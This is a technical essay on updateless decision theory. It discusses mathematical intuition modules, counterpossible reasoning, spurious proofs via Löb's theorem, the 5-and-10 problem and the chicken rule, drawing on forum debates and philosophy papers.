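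The conditions also reject a module that wins. Suppose the module predicts that both copies will return the same output. Each copy then expects 20 from A and 10 from B, so both return A and earn 20. UDT is supposed to make this kind of reasoning possible. But the module fails counterfactual accuracy, because if someone forced copy 1 to return B while copy 2 still returned A, the history would be BA rather than the predicted BB.

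Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor is always right but its code never calls S. If the agent takes one box, the million is in it. Forcing S to return "two boxes" would not affect the predictor's separate code, so the million would still be there. A counterfactually accurate module must therefore value two-boxing at $1,001,000. But an agent with that module would take both boxes, so no one-boxing agent can meet the conditions. A two-boxing agent can meet them, because it expects $1,000 and gets it, and forcing it to take one box would leave it with nothing.

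McAllister wrote that he would not be surprised if counterfactual accuracy, as he had stated it, excluded every winning UDT1 agent in some other game. Newcomb's problem with a separately coded predictor is such a game. He also suspected that counterfactual accuracy would need to be replaced by something far more subtle.

### What an algorithm would have to infer

Nesov had two objections to McAllister's conditions that did not depend on finding a counterexample. His main one was that nobody chooses the module's answers for a particular game. The module's designer chooses a general algorithm that produces the probabilities, and these will change as the algorithm gets more computing time and analyzes the problem better.

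He also asked which of the two surviving modules the agent would have. McAllister answered that the designer could choose between them by any further rule, such as alphabetical order, and would get a winning agent either way. A designer with no such rule would never finish building the agent. McAllister was not optimistic that this would work in general.

Nesov thought the lack of any reason to prefer one survivor counted against certainty. If the designer can't tell whether copy 2 will return A or B, neither can the agent. An algorithm that gave probability 1 to one answer would have had to infer that answer from the problem, and he did not see how it could.

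The game's structure supports him. To work out what copy 2 returns, copy 1 needs to know copy 2's scores. Those scores depend on what copy 2's module predicts about copy 1, and an accurate prediction about copy 1 depends on the answer that copy 1 is trying to find. AB and BA both solve this circular problem, and the payoffs favour neither. An algorithm could reach one only through an arbitrary feature of how it works, such as which input it considers first.

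If the module is uncertain and gives probability 0.5 to each output of the other copy, both outputs score 10 for each copy. A tie-breaking rule that ignores the input then makes both copies choose the same output, so they get nothing in this case either.

Nesov suggested that the module might still have enough information to favor one answer slightly, and that this could be enough to solve the game. Suppose that copy 1's module gives probability 0.51 to copy 2 returning B, whatever copy 1 does. Copy 1 then expects 10.2 from A and 9.8 from B, so it returns A. If copy 2's module gives probability 0.51 to copy 1 returning A, copy 2 returns B and the copies win. But if both modules give probability 0.51 to the other copy returning B, both copies return A and get nothing. The two modules have to favor opposite answers, and a convincing solution would explain why a general algorithm would make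 them do so.

Each copy in the winning case expects 10.2 and gets 20, so the module also fails McAllister's accuracy condition. That condition suits a module that is certain, but an uncertain module can assign reasonable probabilities even if no single game yields the expected amount.

By the end of the exchange, McAllister and Nesov largely agreed about what a solution would look like. McAllister suggested a formal decision theory that would lead a designer to build a UDT1 agent that gets such problems right. Nesov accepted this. He was almost certain that the revised theories would not be formal extensions of UDT1, but he thought they might still give guidelines for designing good UDT1 agents. He described the module as more a scientific problem than an engineering one, because people first have to find out what it is supposed to be. Dai was not sure that McAllister had answered Nesov's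 objection, and asked whether the conditions could extend to games between agents with different preferences.

An agent would still need such an algorithm if its supposition were logically possible. Schwarz asks why functional decision theory doesn't have its agents suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is a contingent claim because agents who choose A are possible. In the copying game, some possible agents return B on input "1" and A on input "2", and others return B on both, so Copy 1 would still need to know how likely each kind is.

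### Choosing the world program

The writer of an example can also settle its answer without mentioning the module, by choosing how the world program represents the problem. A commenter raised this worry about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see whether the million is in the box. In Dai's program, the predictor examines S. The commenter wrote an alternative in which it examines a constant, S1, a separate copy of the agent's code.

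If S and S1 are the same code, the two programs pay the same amount for the output S actually returns. They differ only in what they would pay for an output that S does not return. Replacing S's output also changes the prediction in Dai's program but not in the alternative, where taking both boxes is therefore always worth $1,000 more. The commenter agreed that Dai's program was the right one but wanted to know why. Without an explanation, UDT1 might be assuming the counterfactual dependence it is meant to discover.

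Another commenter replied that the world program is part of the problem's description, so if two faithful translations differ, the problem is underspecified. The first commenter answered that the description gave all the physical facts and that both programs matched them. The programs differed only in what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, which a decision theory is supposed to determine.

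Newcomb's problem supports this answer, since causal and evidential theorists accept the same story about the boxes and still disagree about what to do.

*UDT1.01* makes a related complaint about UDT1.1. In its formal version, an environment is a function that takes the agent's policy and everything it has observed so far, and returns the probabilities of the next observation. With two possible observations, two actions and three time steps, there are 7 situations in which the agent may have to act and 2^7 = 128 policies, so describing the environment takes 128 × 7 × 2 = 1,792 probabilities. With five time steps, there are 31 situations, more than two billion policies and about 133 billion probabilities.

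These numbers include how every predictor would respond to every policy, which is most of what the module has to compute. According to the post, UDT1.1 relies on a huge amount of data that its users put into the problem description, with no explanation of where the data comes from.

### Results that hold for every module

Some conclusions from worked examples don't depend on a hand-picked module. For example, the threshold of 0.01 for paying in the counterfactual mugging is the same for any module. It determines which estimates would lead the agent to pay, but gives no reason to expect the module to produce them.

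Dai's game also reveals a fault in UDT1. The agent gets nothing whenever the module gives both copies the same estimates and the tie-breaking rule ignores the input. McAllister's table doesn't refute this, because it gives the copies different estimates.

The case for UDT1.1 in this game is just as general. Its module must also assign sixteen values, one for each combination of four policies and four histories. A policy specifies both outputs, so only one history fits each policy, and the text of the world program determines every value. A UDT1.1 agent therefore wins with any module that interprets the program correctly. The same holds in the game with payoffs of 20 and 10, where the agent chooses AA and earns 20.

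Two contributors to a later forum discussion disagreed about whether UDT1 can solve a similar game, in which two players in separate rooms win $200 if both press button 2, $100 if both press button 1, and nothing if they press different buttons. The first thought it could. The second replied that UDT1 succeeds only if we assume the right correlation between the players, and that nothing in the theory would reliably lead an agent to believe in that correlation. The first preferred to compare the theories by what an agent can prove, but accepted that the comparison might give a different result with a module, and that the only way to find out was to formalise it.

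Choosing a whole policy removes the need for estimates only when the policy determines the entire history. It doesn't in Newcomb's problem with a separately coded predictor. The program's text leaves open whether the box is full or empty under either policy, so the two-line proof applies again and a suitable module can produce either choice. An example can show that a UDT agent takes one box if its module connects the prediction to its output, but not that a general algorithm would find the connection.

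## Why true answers are not enough

Requiring a module's answers to match what the programs do is not enough to rule out hand-picked modules. In an example from 2010, a module gives only true answers and still leads the agent to a bad choice.

### A module that is truthful and misleading

The example comes from the comments on Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Slepnev represents a decision problem as two deterministic programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both.

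Slepnev's agent chooses by searching for proofs about what world() returns. One commenter considered an agent that instead calls a function that serves as the mathematical intuition module and gives a probability for any logical statement. For each action a and possible utility u, this agent looks up the probability of "agent() = a implies world() = u". It multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

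The commenter once thought we could pick a good function by checking how much probability each candidate gives to false statements. In the counterexample, the world returns 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The function gives 99% probability to both "action 1 implies 1" and "action 2 implies 5". If we round 99% up to certainty, the agent compares 1 with 5, takes action 2 and gets 5.

Both statements are true. In classical logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The agent does not take action 1, so every statement that begins "action 1 implies" is true, including the one with a payoff of 1. The statement about action 2 is true because the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

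| Module | Answer for action 1 | Answer for action 2 | Agent takes | Agent gets | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the code of world() | 1000 | 5 | action 1 | 1000 | none |
| Misleading | 1 | 5 | action 2 | 5 | none |

In this example, the module misleads the agent only if it is very confident. If it gave the payoff of 1000 a probability above about 0.4%, action 1 would score more than 5 and the agent would take it. So the original 99% is enough only if at most about two fifths of the remaining 1% goes to the payoff of 1000. The module has to be this confident only because the payoff is so large. If the payoff were 6 instead, the module could give it a probability of 79% and the agent would still take action 2, since 0.79 × 6 + 0.21 × 1 = 4.95.

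A commenter in the thread concluded that the module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", and attributed this to the difference between truth and provability. The code of world() alone is enough to prove that action 1 implies 1000, but proving that action 1 implies 1 requires first proving that the agent does not take action 1. This suggests that the agent should rely only on statements it can prove, although some proofs about an agent's own action are self-fulfilling.

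Another commenter in the thread had heard the idea from Dai and, after thinking about it for some time, decided that it could not work. The commenter argued that proving the module worked would require too many assumptions about its good behaviour, and that real mathematical intuition does not satisfy them.

One such assumption is McAllister's requirement that the module give probability zero to any history that contradicts the output under consideration. If we extend this to everything that the program's text determines, it excludes the misleading module, because the code of world() gives 1000 for action 1. But it does not help when the text leaves open how the action and the outcome are connected. For example, in the counterfactual mugging with an accurate predictor that never calls S, the module's answer could be that Omega will predict refusal whatever the agent does. The agent then refuses,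 Omega has predicted refusal, and the agent ends with $100 in both runs, as expected. The statement "if the agent pays, Omega predicts refusal" is true because the agent does not pay. All the module's answers are true and consistent with the program's text, yet the agent averages $4,950 less than one that pays.

### Only the answer for the chosen action can fail

The construction works for almost any action. The module predicts that action's actual payoff and a lower payoff for every other action. The agent then takes the action and gets the predicted payoff, so every answer is true. The only exception is an action that yields the lowest utility on the agent's list, because the module can't predict anything lower for the alternatives and can at best produce a tie. Requiring true answers therefore adds little to McAllister's accuracy condition, which already compares the agent's actual utility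 with the utility it expected.

A more refined score has the same limitation. Suppose the designer scores the module by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the history that occurs. This score depends only on the value of M for the output the agent returns and the history that follows. The misleading module could predict 1, 2 or 4 for action 1 and its score would stay the same. If it predicted 6, the agent would take action 1 and get 1000, and the designer could then see that the prediction was wrong.

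A weather forecaster also makes conditional forecasts that nobody can check, such as what a storm would have done if it had turned north. These are usually harmless because the forecast does not affect the storm. But the agent uses the module's estimates to choose its action, so the low estimate for action 1 prevents anyone from seeing what action 1 would yield. An agent that faced this problem a thousand times with the same module would record a correct prediction of 5 each time.

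Adding the truths that the misleading module leaves out would not solve the problem. Suppose the probability function gives 1 to every true implication and 0 to every false one, and the possible utilities are 1, 5 and 1000. If the agent takes action 2, all three implications about action 1 are true, because the agent does not take action 1. The total for action 1 is then 1 + 5 + 1000 = 1006, against 5 for action 2, so the agent should have taken action 1. But if it takes action 1, the total for action 2 is 1006, against 1000 for action 1, so it should have taken action 2. No function can be right about every implication if the agent uses it in this way.

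The calculation goes wrong because the commenter's agent adds up probabilities as if different payoffs for the same action excluded one another. That holds for the action the agent takes, but for any other action all the implications are true. McAllister's definition prevents this error by requiring the probabilities for each output to add up to 1. The module then has to assign higher probabilities to some of the three true statements about the rejected action than to others, but their truth provides no basis for choosing which.

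Another exchange under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* concerned whether any outside standard could settle the matter. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the length of each route does not depend on how anyone searches for it, so one can measure how far a rule of thumb falls short of the best route. A commenter had hoped for a similar standard in decision theory, but found that in Slepnev's approach the meaning of "what would happen if I did X" depended on the algorithm making the decision.

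The answer was to compare what world() returns for different implementations of agent(). In the 2010 example, this shows that the module is misleading, because a program that always returns 1 gets 1000. The comparison works when the world depends on the agent only through calls that an observer can find. The commenter had in mind worlds that also depend on the agent's source code. In those worlds, replacing the agent's program changes what a predictor reads, so the result may reflect the new code as well as the new action.

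### When every answer is true

"Implies" in classical logic is a poor match for the "if it were so" that people use when making decisions. In Stalnaker's analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in a similar form, a conditional is true if its second half holds in the closest possible worlds (those most similar to the actual world) where its first half holds. So a false first half is no longer enough to make the conditional true. If a person could have taken action 1, then "if I had taken action 1, I would have got 1" is false, because the payoff is 1000 in the closest worlds where the person takes action 1.

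This rules out the misleading module only if the alternative action is possible. The agent's program returns 2 in every possible world, so every conditional that begins "if agent() returned 1" is true, whatever payoff it names. The misleading module's answers therefore count as true under the analysis, as they do under classical implication, and the truth of these conditionals gives no basis for ranking actions.

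Soares and Fallenstein note in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that some counterpossibles seem sensible. Their example supposes that P = NP, which means roughly that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P were equal to NP, the internet's cryptography would fail, and this seems right even if someone has proved that P and NP differ. But anything follows from a falsehood, so in a purely formal sense no such counterfactual is more valid than any other.

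Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true. Daniel Nolan's standard example against it concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. Suppose someone says that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. This seems false, since the children would not have known. But under vacuism it is true, and so is the claim that they would not have cared.

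Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of vacuism, grants that people have this intuition but argues that it is mistaken. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2017) defends the intuition against him. In one disputed case, also from Nolan, someone who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7 says, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right." This seems false. Williamson replies that such examples fail when thought through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind give 0 = 1. Someone who gave 0 right answers would therefore have given 1.

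Berto and colleagues reply that this argument relies on the ordinary rules for subtracting 1 from each side, which anyone who supposes that 5 + 7 = 13 has reason to give up. The opposite claim, that the person would have got the sum wrong, depends only on the question, the person's answer and the fact that 11 is not 13.

A module that supposes an impossible output must also drop some facts to avoid a contradiction, and vacuism gives no reason to drop one set of facts rather than another.

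Williamson also tries to explain why the sentence about the children seems false. He suggests that people follow a rule of thumb: once they have accepted "if A, then B", they reject "if A, then not B". The rule is reliable for ordinary suppositions but fails for impossible ones. Berto and colleagues reply that people don't seem to apply it to every counterpossible. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does the version that ends "it would not be raining". They add that Williamson gives no good reason why people should first evaluate the sentence in Nolan's pair that seems true.

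If a module worked by this rule, the agent's payoff would depend on the order in which the module considered statements. If it first accepted "if action 1, then 1000", it would reject "if action 1, then 1", and the agent would get 1000. If it first accepted "if action 1, then 1", it would reject "if action 1, then 1000", and the agent would get 5. According to vacuism, the accepted statement would be true in both cases.

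A vacuist can still give advice by replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, as Schwarz does when he has the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A. But this does not answer the question the module is meant to answer in UDT, which is about the output of one fixed program.

### Choosing the closest impossible world

Nolan and other opponents of vacuism add impossible worlds to the Lewis–Stalnaker analysis. An impossible world represents a way things could not have been, such as 5 + 7 being 13. A counterpossible is true exactly when its second half holds at the closest worlds where its first half holds. In the closest world where Hobbes secretly squares the circle, the children presumably never hear of it.

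In Berto and colleagues' formal version, the usual rules of logic apply at possible worlds. At an impossible world, each sentence is true or false independently of the others, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. For each sentence A, a relation R_A connects a world to the worlds that are like it except that A is true. "If A were so, B would be so" is true at a possible world if B is true at every world R_A connects it to.

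We can apply this to the 2010 example. Let A be "agent() returns 1", and suppose that the agent in fact returns 2. Let G and H be impossible worlds where A is true, with world() returning 1000 at G and 1 at H. If R_A connects the actual world only to G, then world() would return 1000 if the agent returned 1. If R_A connects the actual world only to H, then world() would return 1 if the agent returned 1, and the misleading module is right.

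Both choices satisfy the constraints that Berto and colleagues suggest for R_A. They require A to be true at every world that R_A reaches, and A is true at both G and H. They also require R_A to connect a possible world to itself if A is true there. This guarantees that if A and "if A were so, B would be so" are both true, then B is true. For the module, this means that the answer for the action the agent takes must be correct, and the misleading module already meets that requirement. The requirement doesn't restrict the answer for action 1, because A is false in the actual world.

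A third constraint, Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, makes every possible world closer to the actual one than any impossible world. Ordinary conditional reasoning then remains valid whenever the supposition is possible. But G and H are both impossible, so the condition gives no way to choose between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009, revised 2023) discusses how to rank impossible worlds by closeness to ours. A world where every sentence is true seems as far from ours as any world could be. A world just like ours, except that one man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over, seems much closer. It may even seem closer than a possible world with completely different laws of physics, and several philosophers have used such cases against Nolan's condition. The entry also considers ranking worlds by which logical words behave abnormally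 in them, but calls the question of closeness "quite open". It cites defences as recent as 2021, by Sendłak and by McLoone, of the view that some counterpossibles are false, so the disagreement with vacuists also continues.

The T-shirt example suggests that the closest world is the one with the fewest changes, which would be bad for UDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a separate program, S′, that always returns what S returns, and the agent actually takes both boxes. The closest world where S returns "one box" might differ in no other way. In that world, S′ still returns "two boxes", so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets nothing. Taking both boxes would then be better by $1,000.

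UDT needs the closest world to be a different one, where S′ also returns "one box" and the million is in the box. In that world, both programs return something their code does not produce, but they still agree with each other. Calling that world closer requires giving the agreement between S and S′ more weight than the actual output of S′. A causal decision theorist would reject that weighting, and impossible-worlds semantics is compatible with either view.

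Williamson's objection about identity leads to the same problem. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would also have hit Phosphorus, and Williamson thinks this inference is plainly valid. His opponents can't accept every inference of this form, because they want to deny that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus. Berto and colleagues reply that swapping the names is safe when the supposition is possible, as it is in the rocket example.

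That reassurance does not extend to the module, because what the module supposes is impossible. If S returned "one box", then S would return "one box". To conclude that S′ would return it too, the module has to replace S with S′ in the second half of that conditional, on the grounds that the two always agree. UDT depends on this step whenever the predictor never calls S, but the semantics does not guarantee that the step is valid.

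In the Lewis–Stalnaker analysis, if A logically entails B, then "if A were so, B would be so" is true. With impossible worlds, this conditional can be false, because A can hold at an impossible world where B fails. Williamson objects to losing such principles. Berto and colleagues reply that keeping them all would commit us to saying that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Without the entailment principle, an agent's proof of "S returns Z implies a payoff of 1000" does not by itself establish what would happen if S returned Z.

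Berto and colleagues let context determine which facts stay fixed. They illustrate this with the proof that there is no largest prime. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no number from 2 to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is greater than p. Both claims are acceptable during the proof, where everyone keeps ordinary arithmetic fixed. In a discussion of whether there might be only finitely many numbers, people would no longer assume that every number has a successor.

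People can usually tell from a conversation which facts to keep. A UDT agent's designer would have to write that judgement into an algorithm that works for any output and any world program. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by returning something other than its actual output, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. They knew of no formal method suitable for decision theory that could answer such questions, and they were unsure whether the questions were meaningful or whether a satisfactory general method exists.

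## Replacing the module with proof search

Slepnev's 2010 agent searches for proofs about what the world program returns, instead of getting probabilities from a module, and takes the action with the best proven result. The same code runs on every problem, so nobody can choose its answers to suit an example. The agent also relies only on provable statements, which the commenters who discovered the truthful but misleading module saw as a possible remedy.

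### Acting on the best proof

The agent works in a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules of proof that a computer can check. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough, because statements about programs have equivalents about numbers. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, agent() takes two steps:

1. Go through every proof up to a fixed maximum length and collect the theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
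2. Find the theorem with the highest u and return its a.

In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. The program calls agent() to decide whether to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, then calls it again to work out the payment. One can prove from this code that action 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and action 2 implies $1,000. The proofs don't use the code of agent(), because both calls return the same thing whatever that code is. The agent compares the payoffs and takes one box.

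The agent can also take one box when the predictor's code never calls it. Suppose world() fills the opaque box by calling agent2(), a differently written program that always returns what agent() returns. If the formal system has a short enough proof that the two programs return the same value, the agent can derive the same two theorems as before. Nesov pointed out that the world program doesn't need to contain the agent's code, as long as the agent can prove itself equivalent to some part of that program. Proof search can therefore find some of the logical consequences that Dai wanted the module to handle.

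Slepnev admitted that when the world program calls agent() explicitly, proof search has little advantage over replacing those calls with each action in turn. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider actions it won't take.

### Why the other actions still seem possible

If an agent takes one box, the statement "the agent takes both boxes" is false, and a false statement implies anything. So it is not obvious why the agent doesn't prove that taking both yields a billion dollars.

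Suppose the agent did prove that "agent() = 2" implies that world() returns a billion. A billion would be the highest payoff on its list, so it would take both boxes. The premise "agent() = 2" would then be true, and world() would have to return a billion. But the code of world() returns 1,000 in that case, so the formal system would have proved a falsehood. In general, when the agent acts on a theorem, its action makes the theorem's premise true.

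A commenter used this to show that misleadingly low payoffs can't appear either. Assume that the formal system is consistent and the length limit is generous. Let x be the action the agent takes and y another action, and suppose the agent proves two different payoffs for y. It can then prove that y implies a contradiction, and therefore any payoff, including one higher than the payoff for x. But then it would have taken y instead of x, so it can prove only one payoff for y, the one that follows from the code of world().

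The agent can't use this argument to work out its own action, because the argument depends on the formal system being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A proof that traces the agent's run step by step would be longer than the limit, since the run includes checking every proof up to the limit.

The limit is a weakness because it has to be large enough for the search to reach the proofs that follow from the world's code, and the designer can't determine from the world program how large that is. An alternative is to drop the limit and stop searching as soon as the agent has found a payoff for every action.

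### The 5-and-10 problem

Suppose world() returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. An agent that stops at the first complete set of proofs might find "action 1 implies 5" and "action 2 implies 0". It would then take action 1 and get 5. Both theorems would be true, and the second would be true only because the agent did not take action 2. The argument from consistency no longer rules this out, because the agent stopped before finding "action 2 implies 10".

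This is the 5-and-10 problem, and "action 2 implies 0" is a spurious counterfactual, a statement that is true only because its premise is false and that misleads the agent that uses it. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that such proofs threaten UDT, as Slepnev noted under the username cousin_it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

This shows only that the mistake is consistent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is certain to make it. The agent looks for a proof of any statement of the form "action 1 implies x, and action 2 implies y" where x is greater than y. It takes action 1 if it finds one and action 2 if it runs out of time. With enough search time, it always finds such a proof and takes action 1, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to get 10.

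The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It holds for Peano arithmetic and similar systems. For any statement P, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", then it proves P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove. The system therefore can't prove this for every P, even though we trust its proofs.

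Let P be "action 1 implies 5, and action 2 implies 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds a proof of P or of another statement that favours action 1, so it takes action 1.
2. World() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take action 2, so the second half is true as well. Hence P is true.
3. These two steps rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can reproduce them. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
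4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes action 1.

Extra thinking time doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent needs that time to find the spurious proof in the first place.

The first step depends on how the agent searches. Demski and Garrabrant's agent ignores every proof that favours action 2. A different agent could accept the first proof of this form it finds, whatever the payoffs, and take the better action. Even if P is provable, this agent might first find a proof that the payoffs are 5 and 10, and take action 2. So the first step fails unless the search reaches a proof of P first, and without that step Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

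An agent that checks short proofs first gets 10 here, because the payoffs are easy to read from the code. But if world() performs a long computation before it returns 10, a proof that follows the code must follow that computation too, while a spurious proof can skip it and stay about as short as before.

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, identifies which kinds of agent are vulnerable. A satisficer takes any action it can prove meets a fixed target, such as a payoff of at least 7. It is safe because it needs a theorem only about the action it takes, and the premise of that theorem is true. A maximiser, which compares actions, can go wrong.

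The problem also arises for agents that cannot prove that an action is the best available, as realistic agents rarely can. Fallenstein shows this for a "meliorizer", an agent that abandons its fallback action only if it can prove that another action is better. A spurious proof that taking the fallback yields 1 leads the agent to abandon it. The premise that the agent takes the fallback is then false, so the proof's conclusion does not create a contradiction in the formal system. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer whose fallback is the better action.

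### Valid proofs from a biased search

In cousin_it's example, the agent is separate from the program that finds its proofs. The agent receives a proof and checks every line. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u while every other action yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means.

The payoffs are again 5 and 10. The proof finder, Q, searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q gives it to the agent, and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent checks it, finds no error, takes action 1 and gets 5.

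Nesov explained that Q is dangerous because it discards proofs that follow from the world's code until it finds one it is designed to pass on, and the agent acts on whatever proof it receives. The same method can make the agent take any action, because the claim that this action yields its actual payoff and the others yield no more becomes true once the agent takes it.

This is worse than the truthful but misleading module. Every statement Q supplies is provable as well as true, so requiring provability isn't enough to rule out bad advice. A module must also search for proofs in a suitable way.

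A designer could build Q by accident. To save time, the designer might have the agent first examine the actions that are likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless. If the branch that yields 10 contains a long computation, the agent could then find the spurious proof first. If that branch yielded 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action, so a correct choice is not evidence that the search is sound.

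One commenter asked whether any world program could mislead an agent that simply goes through proofs in order of length, and Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter proposed several candidates, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments for them.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov developed a repair that doesn't depend on the order of the search. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. The agent uses the oracle on programs that search for a proof of a statement and stop when they find one. The agent can then learn whether the statement has a proof of any length, so it needs no limit on proof length.

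Call the formal system F. The agent takes three steps:

1. If F proves "agent() ≠ a" for some action a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which F proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is the chicken rule, which makes the agent do whatever F proves it won't do. Slepnev described this as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had formulated the rule in April 2011.

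Slepnev proved two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** F proves that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies 1,000. Both theorems follow from the code of world(), as they did for the 2010 agent.

**Lemma 2.** If F is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose, for example, that F proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 42. By Lemma 1, F also proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000. The payoff can't be both, so F proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. The chicken rule then makes the agent take action 1, so F has proved a falsehood, which contradicts its soundness. The same reasoning applies to action 2.

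The agent therefore finds exactly two payoffs, whatever order it searches in, and takes one box.

The rule also blocks the argument by Löb's theorem in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose F proves the spurious statement that action 2 implies a payoff of 0. F also proves that action 2 implies a payoff of 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't take action 2. The rule then makes the agent take action 2, and the agent gets 10. A proof of the spurious statement would therefore make it false, whereas in Demski and Garrabrant's version a proof made it true.

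Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "agent() ≠ a" would make F inconsistent. A commenter pointed out that it only makes F unsound, which is weaker, because F might prove the false statement without also proving its opposite. Another commenter showed that F would be inconsistent if a is the first action the agent checks. If F proves "agent() ≠ a", it can also prove that it has done so. F can prove from the agent's code that the agent returns a in that case, so F also proves "agent() = a". For later actions, F would first have to prove that the rule had not already applied to an earlier action, which requires F to prove its own consistency.

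F can't prove Lemma 2 either. The lemma says that F fails to prove certain statements, which implies that F is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. A stronger system, such as standard set theory, can prove that the agent takes one box. The agent's action is therefore a settled mathematical fact that F can't prove, so F is consistent with either action.

### Doing without the oracle

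No real computer has a halting oracle. In March 2012 Slepnev described an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a limit chosen in advance. Fallenstein lists it alongside the chicken rule as one of Slepnev's solutions to the 5-and-10 problem. The agent first searches for proofs until it has a payoff for every action, and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a theorem of the form "agent() ≠ a". If it finds one, it takes action a. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest payoff found in the first search.

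Suppose the first search finds the spurious theorem "action 2 implies 0". The proof has to state this theorem, which refers to the code of world(), so L is probably greater than the length of that code. In simple problems, 10^L is then more than enough to cover the proof that action 2 implies 10. Together the two theorems give a short proof that the agent doesn't take action 2. The second search finds this proof, the agent takes action 2, and the formal system has proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, the first search can't have found the spurious theorem.

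If L is 30, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^30 symbols. A commenter thought L + 1 would be enough, and Slepnev agreed that it should work in practice, though the larger margin made it easier to prove things about the agent.

This version fails when a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the one that follows from the world's code. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a problem but had not found one. His argument for the agent also depends on how the world program is written, and may not carry over to a different program that returns the same value. He accepted this because two such programs can pose different decision problems.

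### Best outcomes first

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that avoids spurious proofs without the chicken rule. It has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each action whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which such a proof exists.

In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent gets 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It moves on to 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

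Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that this agent doesn't take some action a. It would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome, because a false premise implies anything. The agent would find this implication at the start of its list. It would then either take a, which contradicts the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So unless the agent gets the best outcome, there is no such proof for any action, and the agent relies only on genuine implications. As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, an implication that overstates an action's outcome can't mislead the agent, because the agent would take the action and make the premise true.

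The method fails when someone uses it to evaluate a program other than the one running it. Suppose a program always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the method checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his approach made sense only of an agent's suppositions about itself and would fail if one agent used it to reason about another.

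### Objections to the chicken rule

The chicken rule has the same restriction, as it protects only an agent that follows it. Nesov at first thought the rule might solve a long-standing problem, because it forces F to provide a consistent theory of what follows from each possible action. He then saw that such theories are easier to get by replacing the agent inside the world program with an equivalent program that F can't analyse. But this requires finding every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem. An agent that follows the chicken rule makes itself unpredictable to F without such a search. Nesov was not sure how an outside observer could get the same result for an ordinary agent.

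The rule also ignores payoffs, so the agent must take even a disastrous action if F proves that the agent won't take it. F never proves this if it is sound, but F can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can't confirm that the rule is safe. A designer has to trust the axioms on other grounds. Slepnev's readers were willing to trust Peano arithmetic, but a system that includes beliefs about the physical world would be harder to trust.

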